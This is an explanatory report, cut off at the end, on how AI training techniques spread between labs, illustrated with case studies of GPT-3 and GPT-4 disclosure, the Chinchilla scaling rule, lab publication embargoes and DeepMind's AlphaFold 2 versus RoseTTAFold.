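# How AI techniques pass from one lab to another

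## What passes between AI labs, and the routes it takes

AI labs are the companies and research groups that develop artificial intelligence models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek. They compete hard, but when one lab finds a better way to build or train a model, others usually have an equivalent within months or years. The inventor may have published the method, or a rival may have hired someone who knew it, worked it out from a product, or found it independently. Researchers call this spread "diffusion". *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Rethink Priorities' set of case studies of models resembling OpenAI's GPT-3, uses the term to cover trained models, code, datasets and algorithmic insights. Diffusion matters for safety because an inventor who thinks a method is dangerous may want to withhold it, which works only until others can get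 it another way.

### Models, weights and training

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Most current models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. During training, software runs the model on a very large number of examples and keeps adjusting the weights to reduce the model's mistakes.

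The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. Pre-training gives the model its general knowledge. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training shapes the model for use, often by reinforcement learning, in which the developer's software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

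A lab can offer the finished model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers' programs query the model through an application programming interface, or API. Or it can put the weights online for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight".

### Four things a rival can get

Suppose Lab A invents a new way to reward a model during reinforcement learning, and the model then solves far more hard mathematics problems. Lab B wants the same result.

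The least information that can reach Lab B is an existence proof, the knowledge that something works. If Lab A announces only a score, Lab B's researchers learn that the problem has a solution but not what Lab A did. A manager who would have refused to allocate computing time to a hunch may now agree to it. The research group Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that other athletes soon matched once one man had set it. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), other labs see a breakthrough, realise they can do it too, and put a lot of effort into reimplementation, which means writing their own version independently.

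Lab B might instead learn the technique itself, which can be very short. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told US senators that such secrets often amount to a few sentences, perhaps only one (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

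Lab B's first attempts may fail even when it has the technique. Lab A's engineers have learned which settings make a large training run collapse and which alarming graphs are harmless, but they never wrote it down. This is called tacit knowledge, and the classic study of it concerns lasers. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed the laboratories that tried to build a new kind of gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had it running early in 1968, but the work was secret until 1970. The device was not large and cost £500 to £2,000, much of it for equipment that any laser laboratory would own. Somebody who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. Yet according to Collins, interviewed in Physics Today's *Q&A*, everyone who worked from written articles alone failed. The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had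 to be short, because a long one has too much inductance (it resists sudden changes in current). People who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, but those who had only the circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to work.

AI training methods are easier to copy than lasers in one respect, because much of a training method exists as code, which includes details that a circuit diagram leaves out. The code does not record what the engineers tried and gave up.

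Finally, Lab B may get the capability, meaning what the trained model can do, without learning how to produce it. If Lab A releases its weights, or a thief copies them, Lab B can on the same day run a model that solves the mathematics problems. Its researchers may still have no idea how Lab A trained the model, and so be no better able to train their own next one.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, draws the same contrast with a real method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers as the reward. An outsider who had obtained the method before it was published would have had no model to deploy, but could have used it to improve every language model they trained from then on. They would have needed enough computing power to train one, without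 which a technique is of little use to a lab.

### The routes

A route is a way by which any of this reaches another lab.

| Route | How it works | What it mostly carries |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and preprints | The inventors describe the method in public, in a preprint before peer review | Technique |
| Talks | Researchers present or discuss results in person | Existence proof, often part of the technique |
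| Open code and weights | Anyone can download the program, the trained model, or both | Technique from code, capability from weights |
| Job moves | A researcher joins a rival or founds one | Tacit knowledge and technique |
| Product and API behaviour | Outsiders study what a released model does, and how fast | Existence proof, hints of the technique |
| Distillation | A rival trains its own model on another model's outputs | Capability |
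| Independent rediscovery | Another group finds the method by itself | Nothing passes |
| Theft | An intruder or an insider copies files or messages | Technique or capability |

Most downloadable models are released without their training pipeline or datasets, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), though people often call them all "open source". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the weights can reveal some of the innovations behind a model. Still, a download mainly transfers capability rather than method. A lab can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot undo the release.

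Tacit knowledge passes between labs mainly through people who change jobs. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites earlier research on "learning by hiring", in which firms acquired know-how by recruiting engineers from employers that had it. That research covers inventors and engineers in general, so applying it to AI is an inference, though a natural one. Non-disclosure agreements and trade-secret law can limit what a researcher reveals about a specific project, but, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues, the researcher still takes general methods and judgement to the next job.

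News of a result spreads even more easily. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers mentioned insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting about capabilities. Half of the 20 who gave a clear view expected labs to keep models capable of AI research for internal use. One interviewee thought a lab would hold back its largest model partly because releasing it risks distillation. Holding back a model keeps rivals from using it or training on its outputs, but the lab's staff can still tell outsiders what it can do.

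Theft is another documented route. Toner cites an attacker who got into OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology. The attacker needed only staff messages for this, not the model weights, which for a leading model probably take up several terabytes. Toner also cites Linwei Ding, a Google employee whom a US court convicted in January 2026 of taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips.

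The table includes rediscovery, even though nothing passes between the labs, because from outside it can look like any of the other routes. If Lab B announces Lab A's reward method six months later, Lab B's researchers may have heard about it, guessed it from Lab A's score, or been working on it all along, and they may not be sure which.

### What makes a technique easy or hard to keep

RAND's term for a technique is "algorithmic insight". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define it as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system's efficiency, performance, deployability or some similar quality. They count both the idea and its practical implementation. Their examples fall into three groups by stage:

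- before and during the main training, such as the transformer, the network design behind most current models;
- after it, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback;
- in use, such as speculative decoding, where a small model drafts text and a large one checks it, which saves time.

The definition excludes weights, raw data and computing power. It also excludes general knowledge that is public, unless a lab has built it into a proprietary implementation.

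Size, access and medium help determine how such an insight leaks. A person can memorise a trick that fits in a sentence, but not a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code. Access is the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs, any of whom might talk or leave. Medium is where the insight resides, which may be code, a design document, a slide for the board or somebody's head, and is often all of these at once. Lab A can therefore lock its code repository and still lose its reward method if an employee describes it to someone over lunch.

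Techniques that take more information to convey are easier to guard, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between a technique's size and its value. Participants in their workshop pointed out that the transformer's attention mechanism, among the most consequential ideas in the field, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The study rests on the judgement of 20 experts and a literature review, so it is better evidence of how techniques could leak than of how often they do.

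Observability is whether outsiders can detect an insight from the product. Reasoning models are a clear example of an observable insight. They write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Even if the provider hides those steps, customers notice the wait and the better mathematics. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. According to Epoch AI, several labs followed within months, some using several times less computing power for training. Rivals could see the concept from the product, but they still had to find a recipe that worked.

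At the other end, some training tricks leave no trace in the finished model. Training normally fills a chip's memory with intermediate results. Gradient checkpointing, published in 2016, discards most of them and recalculates them when they are needed, so a larger model fits on the same hardware. The calculations produce the same model either way, so customers could not have discovered the trick by asking the model questions if the inventors had kept it secret.

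The last two properties affect how much anyone would want the insight. Transferability is how well it carries over to other models, tasks and hardware. A reward method that works only for geometry is less valuable than one that also improves programming. Shelf life is how long the insight stays valuable before something better replaces it or somebody else finds it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say this can range from weeks to years. They also report that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. On that trend, a secret that halves a lab's computing needs is worth about eight months of the whole field's ordinary progress.

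### Why an inventor might want delay

Some inventors want that lead so they can test the safety of what they have made before others build on it. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of its model Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, because the company was unsure of the model's safety and unsure that it wanted to "kick off a race". In such a race, competition could push every developer to cut precautions, which Bengio and colleagues call a race to the bottom. OpenAI likewise reported six months of safety work before it released GPT-4. Both companies were delaying a product, and a technique is harder to hold back, but the same reasoning applies, because a lab has little time to be careful if its rivals have the method within weeks. Some methods are also dangerous in themselves. Those applied after training are often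 cheap, so a small group could use them to strengthen a model it had downloaded. But many techniques make AI better or cheaper at everything, including medicine, and people disagree about whether the world gains from their spread. Secrecy also helps a company's profits, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a lab is being cautious or merely competitive.

### Three questions for each case

It helps to compare cases by what the route carried, how fast, and who could have stopped it. A route carries one or more of the four things above, and a rival's success often looks like the transfer of a technique when only an existence proof got through. Speed means lead time, the interval between one lab having a technique and a rival having a working equivalent. Lead time is easy to measure wrongly because the public sees announcements, and the work may have started long before. The inventor, an employer,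 a conference organiser, a government or a customer's account manager may have had the power to stop the transfer, and in some cases nobody did.

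## From the GPT-3 paper to the GPT-4 report

A lab can stop sharing its techniques through papers whenever it chooses. OpenAI largely did so in under three years. In May 2020, it described its language model GPT-3 in enough detail for another lab to build the same network. In March 2023, it announced GPT-4 without revealing even the model's size. Rivals' work between the two releases gives a rough idea of how much a paper helps them.

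### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that a large enough language model can perform a new task given a few examples in its input, with no further training. For example, if a user types some English words with their French translations and then one more English word, the model gives the French translation of that word.

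The GPT-3 paper also explained how to build the model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (or weights) in 96 layers, each 12,288 units wide. These figures are consistent. Each layer in a transformer of this kind has about 12 × width² parameters, and 96 × 12 × 12,288² is about 174 billion. Most of the remaining parameters represent the model's vocabulary.

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They reported the number of tokens the model processed between adjustments to its weights (3.2 million) and the learning rate, which controls the size of those adjustments (0.00006). They also gave these figures for seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, so a rival could practice the method on a small model at low cost. They trained the models on Nvidia V100 chips in a cluster that Microsoft provided, and reported this too.

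The training data came from five sources. Web pages from the public archive Common Crawl made up 60% of the text used in training, and a second web collection made up 22%. Two sets of online books supplied 8% each and Wikipedia 3%. The team had filtered 45 terabytes of Common Crawl text down to 570 gigabytes. They then sampled the better sources more often, so training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered web pages. They reported that a bug had caused their filter to miss some overlaps between the training text and the test questions, and that retraining would have cost too much.

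OpenAI kept the weights and the training code, and outsiders could use GPT-3 only through its API.

### How quickly others had an equivalent

Ben Cottier, who wrote the case studies for Rethink Priorities, followed nine models of this type, including GPT-3. He did most of the research between April and August 2022. He built a database from published sources and consulted about 30 experts, roughly 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

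DeepMind, the London lab owned by Google's parent company, had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. It published the Gopher paper in December 2021, so OpenAI's lead appeared to be 19 months, judging by announcements. Cottier estimates that DeepMind held its paper back for nine months and that OpenAI had held back the GPT-3 paper for four.

The first openly shared equivalent of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, appeared 23 months after it. Meta built the model as a deliberate copy and offered the weights to researchers who applied. Cottier estimates that Meta spent about $6 million on computing in total, compared with OpenAI's $49 million, partly because chips had improved. He knew of only one other group that had tried to replicate GPT-3, the volunteer collective EleutherAI, and it had not succeeded.

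Most of the labs that caught up with GPT-3 changed something in the published method and trained a model of similar ability, rather than copying GPT-3 exactly. Cottier calls this incremental research, and he found nine such models before Meta's. The cost of computing was the main obstacle for other labs, followed by a shortage of people who could keep a very large training run going.

The detailed settings, such as learning rates and layer counts, mattered less than one might expect. Cottier estimates that publishing all of them saves a copier about 8% of the computing cost, with a plausible range of 1% to 20%. EleutherAI saved perhaps a month by adopting OpenAI's numbers. It then lost about two months because no suitable training code was public, while Meta, with more resources, lost about two weeks.

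The GPT-3 paper helped OpenAI's strongest rivals mainly by showing that such a model was possible. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers, but according to Cottier they weren't convinced that models like GPT-3 would be so useful, or that making them bigger would improve them so predictably. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that colleagues had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, but that it added "an organizational push". Cottier thinks that if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor its earlier work on scaling, someone else would have made one of the two discoveries in about six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

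He left leaks and espionage out of the study because they did not seem to have played a part. Their apparent absence is weak evidence, since a lab that benefits from a leak has no reason to mention it. Many of his other figures are educated guesses that could be wrong by a large factor. The ordering is more believable than the numbers because it fits what the labs did. Meta had nearly all the published details and still needed two years, while DeepMind needed seven months.

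### What one finding can carry: Chinchilla

Some papers help rival labs far more than a list of settings would. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised that a lab with ten times as much computing power should make its model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Other labs followed this advice. DeepMind gave Gopher 280 billion parameters, far more than GPT-3 had, but trained it on the same number of tokens, 300 billion.

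Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this advice was wrong. The team, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best balance in three ways, one of which was to fit a formula for the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

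L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no model could avoid. The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is for too little data. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so on a fixed compute budget a lab can increase N only by reducing D. Loss is lowest when N grows as the budget to the power β/(α+β) and D grows as the budget to the power α/(α+β). If α and β are equal, both powers are one half. The three methods gave powers between 0.46 and 0.54, so model and data should grow at about the same rate.

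The practical rule is about 20 tokens for every parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the figure as calibrated from real training runs rather than derived directly from the formula. The rule makes the budget 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². Gopher's training had used 5.76 × 10²³ operations. Dividing by 120 and taking the square root gives 69 billion parameters, and 20 times that is 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind trained almost exactly this model, with 70 billion parameters, and named it Chinchilla. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and, at a quarter of the size, took much less compute to run.

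The earlier advice was wrong partly because of how the OpenAI researchers had set the learning rate. Engineers lower this rate gradually during training, and a model does best when the rate stops falling at about the point where the training data runs out. The OpenAI researchers had used one schedule for runs of every length, which made the results of shorter runs worse than necessary and biased the conclusion towards bigger models. DeepMind had to redo the experiments to discover this, but a rival who read the paper needed only the resulting ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

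Cottier estimates that the rule cuts the computing needed for a GPT-3 equivalent to about a third. At the rate of improvement RAND reported, that saving equals about a year of progress by the whole field. DeepMind made the rule public when it published the paper, and nobody else could have stopped it. OpenAI cited the paper a year later in its GPT-4 report, although it may have found the rule independently.

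Developers now treat the rule more as a reference point than as a set of instructions. It minimises the cost of training, but a company with many customers also pays every time someone uses the model. Because small models are cheap to run, developers train them on far more text than the rule suggests. *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024) cited Meta's Llama 3 models as examples of training on ten times the recommended amount.

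### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI announced in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it would give no further details of the architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method.

| | GPT-3, May 2020 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 175 billion parameters | Withheld |
| Design | Transformer, with layers, widths and attention pattern | "Transformer-style" |
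| Data | Five sources with their shares, 300 billion tokens | Public and licensed data |
| Training settings | Batch size and learning rate for eight model sizes | Withheld |
| Hardware | Nvidia V100 chips | Withheld |
| Further training | None | Reinforcement learning from human feedback, no details |

It gave its reasons in one phrase, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

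Rivals that had doubted whether another large investment would pay off still learned from the GPT-4 report that it could. GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%.

OpenAI also explained how it had forecast GPT-4's loss. Its engineers trained small models by the same methods, fitted a curve to their losses and extended it to GPT-4's computing budget. The small models each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the forecast, made shortly after the main run began, was accurate. The engineers used a similar method to forecast GPT-4's success on most of a set of programming problems, from models with up to a thousandth of its computing power. Such forecasts are useful for planning very large runs, which are too expensive to repeat several times. OpenAI did not publish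 the methods that made training so predictable. It also set GPT-4's computing power to 1 on its graphs, so readers could not get the real amount from them.

*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), written that same month, includes an attempt to infer GPT-4's size from the graph and the older scaling rules. The estimate implied about 28 trillion training tokens, while the largest reported dataset had 1.4 trillion. An estimate so far from known practice was little help in building the model.

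### What came out anyway

In the summer of 2023, press reports described GPT-4 as a "mixture of experts". The most widely repeated account gave it about 1.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI did not confirm the reports.

In a mixture of experts, some layers contain several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only one or a few of them. The model can therefore have far more weights without doing much more arithmetic per token.

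The mixture-of-experts design was already public. A year before the GPT-4 report, Hoffmann and colleagues listed two published examples from Google researchers: the Switch transformer (1.7 trillion parameters) and GLaM (1.2 trillion). It was less clear whether the design was worth using in the very largest models. Hoffmann and colleagues cited research in which its advantage shrank as models grew, but they suspected that the research understated the benefit because every model in it was trained on the same amount of data.

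If the reports were right, OpenAI had settled that question by relying on the design for its flagship product. The press coverage mostly gave rivals evidence that a technique already available to them worked. Rivals would still have needed to learn how to keep training stable for such a large model, and which data to use. OpenAI had already used its control over what it published, and keeping this information from rivals would also have required stopping people from talking.

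### The retreat at Google and Meta

Cottier found that the developers of all nine models he studied, including Google and DeepMind, had published the models' architectures and training settings. In 2022 he was 70% confident that the leading labs would become more closed.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind, by then merged with Google's other main AI group, had formally tightened its vetting of papers. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the lab now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one researcher told the newspaper. Google researchers had published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT-3 on it. The Financial Times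 spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

Google also became slower to publish safety information. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety report, although it had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Fortune (2025) later reported that Google published a simplified six-page document three weeks after the release.

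Meta has been less consistent. It made its name in AI with the downloadable Llama models, then kept its newer Muse models closed. On 15 October 2026 it partly reversed this by releasing the weights of Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. OpenAI had refused to give any such figures for GPT-4. The release also included software support for further training, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). But Meta is keeping its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang, who speaks for the company on AI, cited security and performance, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

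The most systematic measure of how much AI companies disclose is Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in which researchers from Stanford and other universities rate companies on 100 indicators each year. In the 2025 edition, the average score for 13 companies was 41, down 17 points from the year before. The French company Mistral's score fell 37 points, Meta's 29 and OpenAI's 14. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored nothing for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

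Scores fell partly because the researchers made several indicators stricter and added companies they had not rated before, two of which tied for last place. The zeros for model information are better evidence, because they don't depend on a comparison with earlier years. The share of companies that agreed to submit their own transparency reports also dropped, from 74% to 30%.

By December 2026 outsiders knew even less about the newest models. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) found that the developers of the leading models had not published how much computing power they used to train any of them. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate such figures from indirect evidence, with errors of up to a factor of 30, but they could make no estimate for nearly all the leading models of the past year. The companies calculate the number because they have to report it to regulators.

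### Who still publishes

Several Chinese companies, notably DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, still describe their training methods in detail and release weights. They don't do well on Stanford's index, where DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. The index also covers matters such as how people use a model and what the company does about harm, so a lab can publish a method that rivals find very useful and still score low.

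Even these labs rarely publish everything. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. Publicly funded and non-profit groups tend to disclose the most. Mozilla cites a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Outsiders can study every stage of such a model, but these groups seldom have the money to train at the scale of the leading companies.

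This limits what the closed labs gain by not publishing. An embargo helps a lab most when nobody else is close to the same idea. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, which is less than DeepMind's six-month embargo. That gap is in capability, and a rival can reach the same performance by a different method. Still, by the time DeepMind releases an embargoed paper, anyone may be able to download a model as good as the one the paper helped to build.

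### Commercial and safety reasons for silence

OpenAI gave its commercial and safety reasons together, so its wording doesn't show how much each one mattered. What a lab withholds, and from whom, is better evidence. A company that mainly feared misuse would hide dangerous methods but want outsiders to see its safety tests.

OpenAI's conduct in 2023 partly fits that description. It published a long account of GPT-4's risks and said it planned to give more technical details to third parties who could advise on how to weigh competition and safety against openness. Concern for safety also led it to publish one of the most useful technical parts of the report, the section on forecasting, which it justified by arguing that developers ought to know what a model will be able to do before they train it.

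Google's conduct is harder to explain in this way, since it failed to publish the safety report on time. DeepMind's embargo looks commercial too. Researchers told the Financial Times that the lab had held back work that showed Google's models in a poor light and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Neither kind of paper would have taught a rival how to build a dangerous system, and the second might have helped OpenAI fix the weaknesses in its models.

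Disclosing how much computing power a lab used would help a competitor decide how much to spend, but it would not reveal a method. Ritchie argues that the public needs this figure to judge whether progress comes mainly from more chips, which take years to build, or from better techniques, which could advance much faster.

Secrecy delays a lab's rivals whatever the motive for it. Cottier expected labs to become more secretive largely to protect their lead and their intellectual property, and he still thought this would make the world safer. But a lab that keeps a method secret for commercial reasons will also disclose it when those reasons change. DeepMind's embargo lasts six months whether or not anyone has used the time to check whether the method is dangerous.

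## AlphaFold: a talk, a paper and code released at different times

DeepMind released its protein-structure systems in stages, years before it began to hold papers back. It described AlphaFold 2 in a talk in December 2020. In July 2021 it published the paper, the weights and the code for running the model, but it never released the training code. It published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 and released the code six months later. Outsiders tried to copy the systems at each stage, so the dates show roughly how much each release helped them.

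### The problem and the contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues noted in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that experimenters had worked out the shapes of about 100,000 proteins, out of billions with known amino acid sequences. Biologists therefore wanted programs that could predict the shape from the sequence.

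A contest called CASP tests such programs every two years. The organisers collect structures that experimenters have solved but not yet made public, and give the competitors only the sequences. The main score, from 0 to 100, is the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places within a set distance of their true position, averaged over four distances (1, 2, 4 and 8 angstroms). A carbon atom is about 1.4 angstroms wide.

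At the 2020 contest, CASP14, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 and made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 angstroms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. David Baker's group at the University of Washington was the runner-up. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who had built a rival system, wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that he had not expected scores above 90 until the late 2020s.

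### What the talk disclosed

DeepMind explained the system in a talk of about 30 minutes on 1 December 2020. The slides, *AlphaFold 2* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2020), listed the databases and search programs DeepMind had used, all of them public, and included a diagram of the network.

Programs that predict protein structures start by lining up the protein's sequence with those of related proteins from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. Earlier programs reduced this alignment to statistics about pairs of positions and gave the network only those. AlphaFold 2 took in the alignment itself. Its network kept one table for the alignment and one for the pairs of amino acids, and repeatedly used each to update the other. A final module treated the amino acids as separate rigid bodies and moved them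 into place in three dimensions. DeepMind trained the whole network "end to end", which means that errors in the final structure led to adjustments in every part of it.

The slides did not explain how to build most of these parts. AlQuraishi complained that the presentation "barely resembled a methods talk". He could not tell how the system got from its table of pairs to positions in space. DeepMind had been more open at the previous contest in 2018, when its team gave two talks on the first AlphaFold and answered questions at a poster. According to AlQuraishi, many groups could reproduce that system right away. This time DeepMind promised a peer-reviewed paper and said it was working on broad access, but gave no date for either.

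### How Baker's group built RoseTTAFold

Baker's group did not wait for the paper. Its members list what they took from the talk in Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*:

- using the raw alignment as input
- attention, the mechanism behind transformers, which relates distant parts of the chain better than the older image-processing methods
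- two tables that exchange information
- a module that refines the atoms' coordinates directly
- end-to-end training

Several of these ideas were already public. AlQuraishi and another group had each built an end-to-end system, though neither was competitive. Facebook researchers were developing an attention network for alignments at about the same time as DeepMind. Baker's group learned from the talk which ideas to combine, and from the contest results that the combination was worth months of work. AlQuraishi argued that the results had turned many of the field's remaining problems into engineering problems, because people now knew a solution was possible.

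The group had to work out for itself how the tables should exchange information, and tried many arrangements. The best of these early versions easily beat the program the group had entered in the contest. The researchers then added a third track, not described in the talk, which holds a rough three-dimensional structure from early on and exchanges information with the two tables. As they understood it, AlphaFold 2 computed positions in space only after it had finished with the tables. Adding the third track improved accuracy further with the same training data.

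The researchers also lacked enough memory on their graphics chips to train on a large protein whole, so they trained on pairs of fragments totalling 260 amino acids and combined the predictions afterwards. DeepMind's paper later showed that the company had also trained on fragments, initially 256 amino acids long.

The result, RoseTTAFold, entered a continuous blind test called CAMEO on 15 May 2021, five and a half months after the talk. The group released it in June and published in *Science* on 15 July, the same day DeepMind's paper appeared in *Nature*.

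### How close it came

RoseTTAFold beat every CASP14 entry except AlphaFold 2 when Baek and colleagues ran it on the contest's proteins. The press release from UW Medicine at the University of Washington, *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*, described DeepMind's performance as "largely recreated". Baek and colleagues were more careful, and wrote that their system was still not as good as DeepMind's. The contest's structures were no longer secret by then, so CAMEO is a fairer test. RoseTTAFold outperformed all the other servers compared there on 69 medium and hard proteins over five weeks, but the comparison did not include AlphaFold 2.

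Baek and colleagues gave several possible reasons for the shortfall: their hardware limited the size of the model, DeepMind might have used a better design or training objective, and DeepMind used far more computing power for each prediction. DeepMind had reported using several chips for days on a single protein, while RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on a gaming card after a database search of an hour and a half. But this extra computing probably explains little of the gap. DeepMind had run part of its network many times and averaged the results, and Jumper and colleagues later found that this made the system eight times slower for almost no gain in accuracy.

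The differences in design and training look more important. In July DeepMind described several methods that its slides had not explained:

- Recycling, in which the network takes its own output as a new input and improves it, up to three more times.
- Triangle updates, which use the fact that if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. The network passes information among the three pairs so that it can learn to keep them consistent.
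- Self-distillation, in which DeepMind used a first version of the model to predict about 350,000 structures, kept the confident predictions and trained a new version on a mixture of these and real structures.

Baker's group had tried something like recycling by feeding finished predictions back into the network. This produced some better structures, but the program could not reliably identify them.

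Outsiders also guessed wrong about the module that refines coordinates. In its slides, DeepMind had called it an "equivariant transformer", meaning that if you rotate the input, the output rotates with it. Other researchers had recently published a design with almost the same name. AlQuraishi assumed that DeepMind's was similar, and Baker's group used the published one, but DeepMind had built something quite different. As AlQuraishi pointed out in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), DeepMind's own tests showed that removing either the module or recycling alone hardly affected accuracy, while removing both reduced it considerably.

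### How much time the talk saved

Soon after the contest, AlQuraishi guessed that academics would have needed ten years to reach AlphaFold 2 by themselves, and a friend guessed two. After reading the paper, AlQuraishi changed his estimate to at least five or six. None of these guesses is reliable. RoseTTAFold, from Baker's group, did not fully match AlphaFold 2, but it closed much of the gap in under six months. Members of the group credit the talk for specific ideas, which is unusually direct evidence that a talk transferred a technique.

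DeepMind's true lead was longer than five and a half months. AlphaFold 2 made its contest predictions between May and July 2020, so DeepMind had a working system about a year before RoseTTAFold entered CAMEO. Competitors learned how good it was only when the results came out at the end of 2020.

DeepMind could have prevented the transfer by saying less or by staying out of the contest. If it had entered and explained nothing, its scores would still have been proof that such results were possible, as OpenAI's o1 later was for reasoning models. AlQuraishi thought DeepMind chose problems like this one partly to attract attention, and a public contest was the most convincing way to do so.

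### What the paper and code added

AlQuraishi, who reviewed the paper for the journal, said that DeepMind's plan to publish its code dated from well before the rival system RoseTTAFold appeared. Some people had assumed that DeepMind published because of pressure from RoseTTAFold. If he is right, RoseTTAFold did not make DeepMind release its code any sooner, though it gave biologists a usable tool a month earlier.

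The paper's long supplement described the algorithms step by step. *AlphaFold 2 is here*, a commentary written that summer, called the supplement as detailed as anyone could wish and noted that the code refers to its sections. The weights were also released, so anyone with a suitable chip could run AlphaFold 2 itself. RoseTTAFold remained useful because, according to *Deep learning and protein structure modeling* (Baek and Baker, 2022), the two systems together predicted how proteins bind to each other more accurately than either did alone.

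A paper does not always match its code, and a rival with only the paper would not know when they differ. The draft that AlQuraishi reviewed included a scheme for joining distant fragments of a protein during training. DeepMind removed the scheme from the final version because the contest system had not used it. OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold 2, follows the code where the paper and the code differ, according to its documentation.

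But DeepMind had released only the inference code, which runs a finished model. To make a new version for a new task, a lab also needs the training code, which produces the model's weights. DeepMind retrained AlphaFold 2 on groups of proteins that bind together to make AlphaFold-Multimer, which became the best system for predicting the structures of such groups. For some time, nobody else could retrain the model this way.

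Outsiders also found it harder to check what the model had learned. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024) studied proteins that can take two different shapes. It could not check directly whether AlphaFold 2's training set contained both shapes, because DeepMind had not released that set. The study instead searched OpenFold's training set, the closest substitute, and found all of the structures there.

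### What OpenFold had to reconstruct

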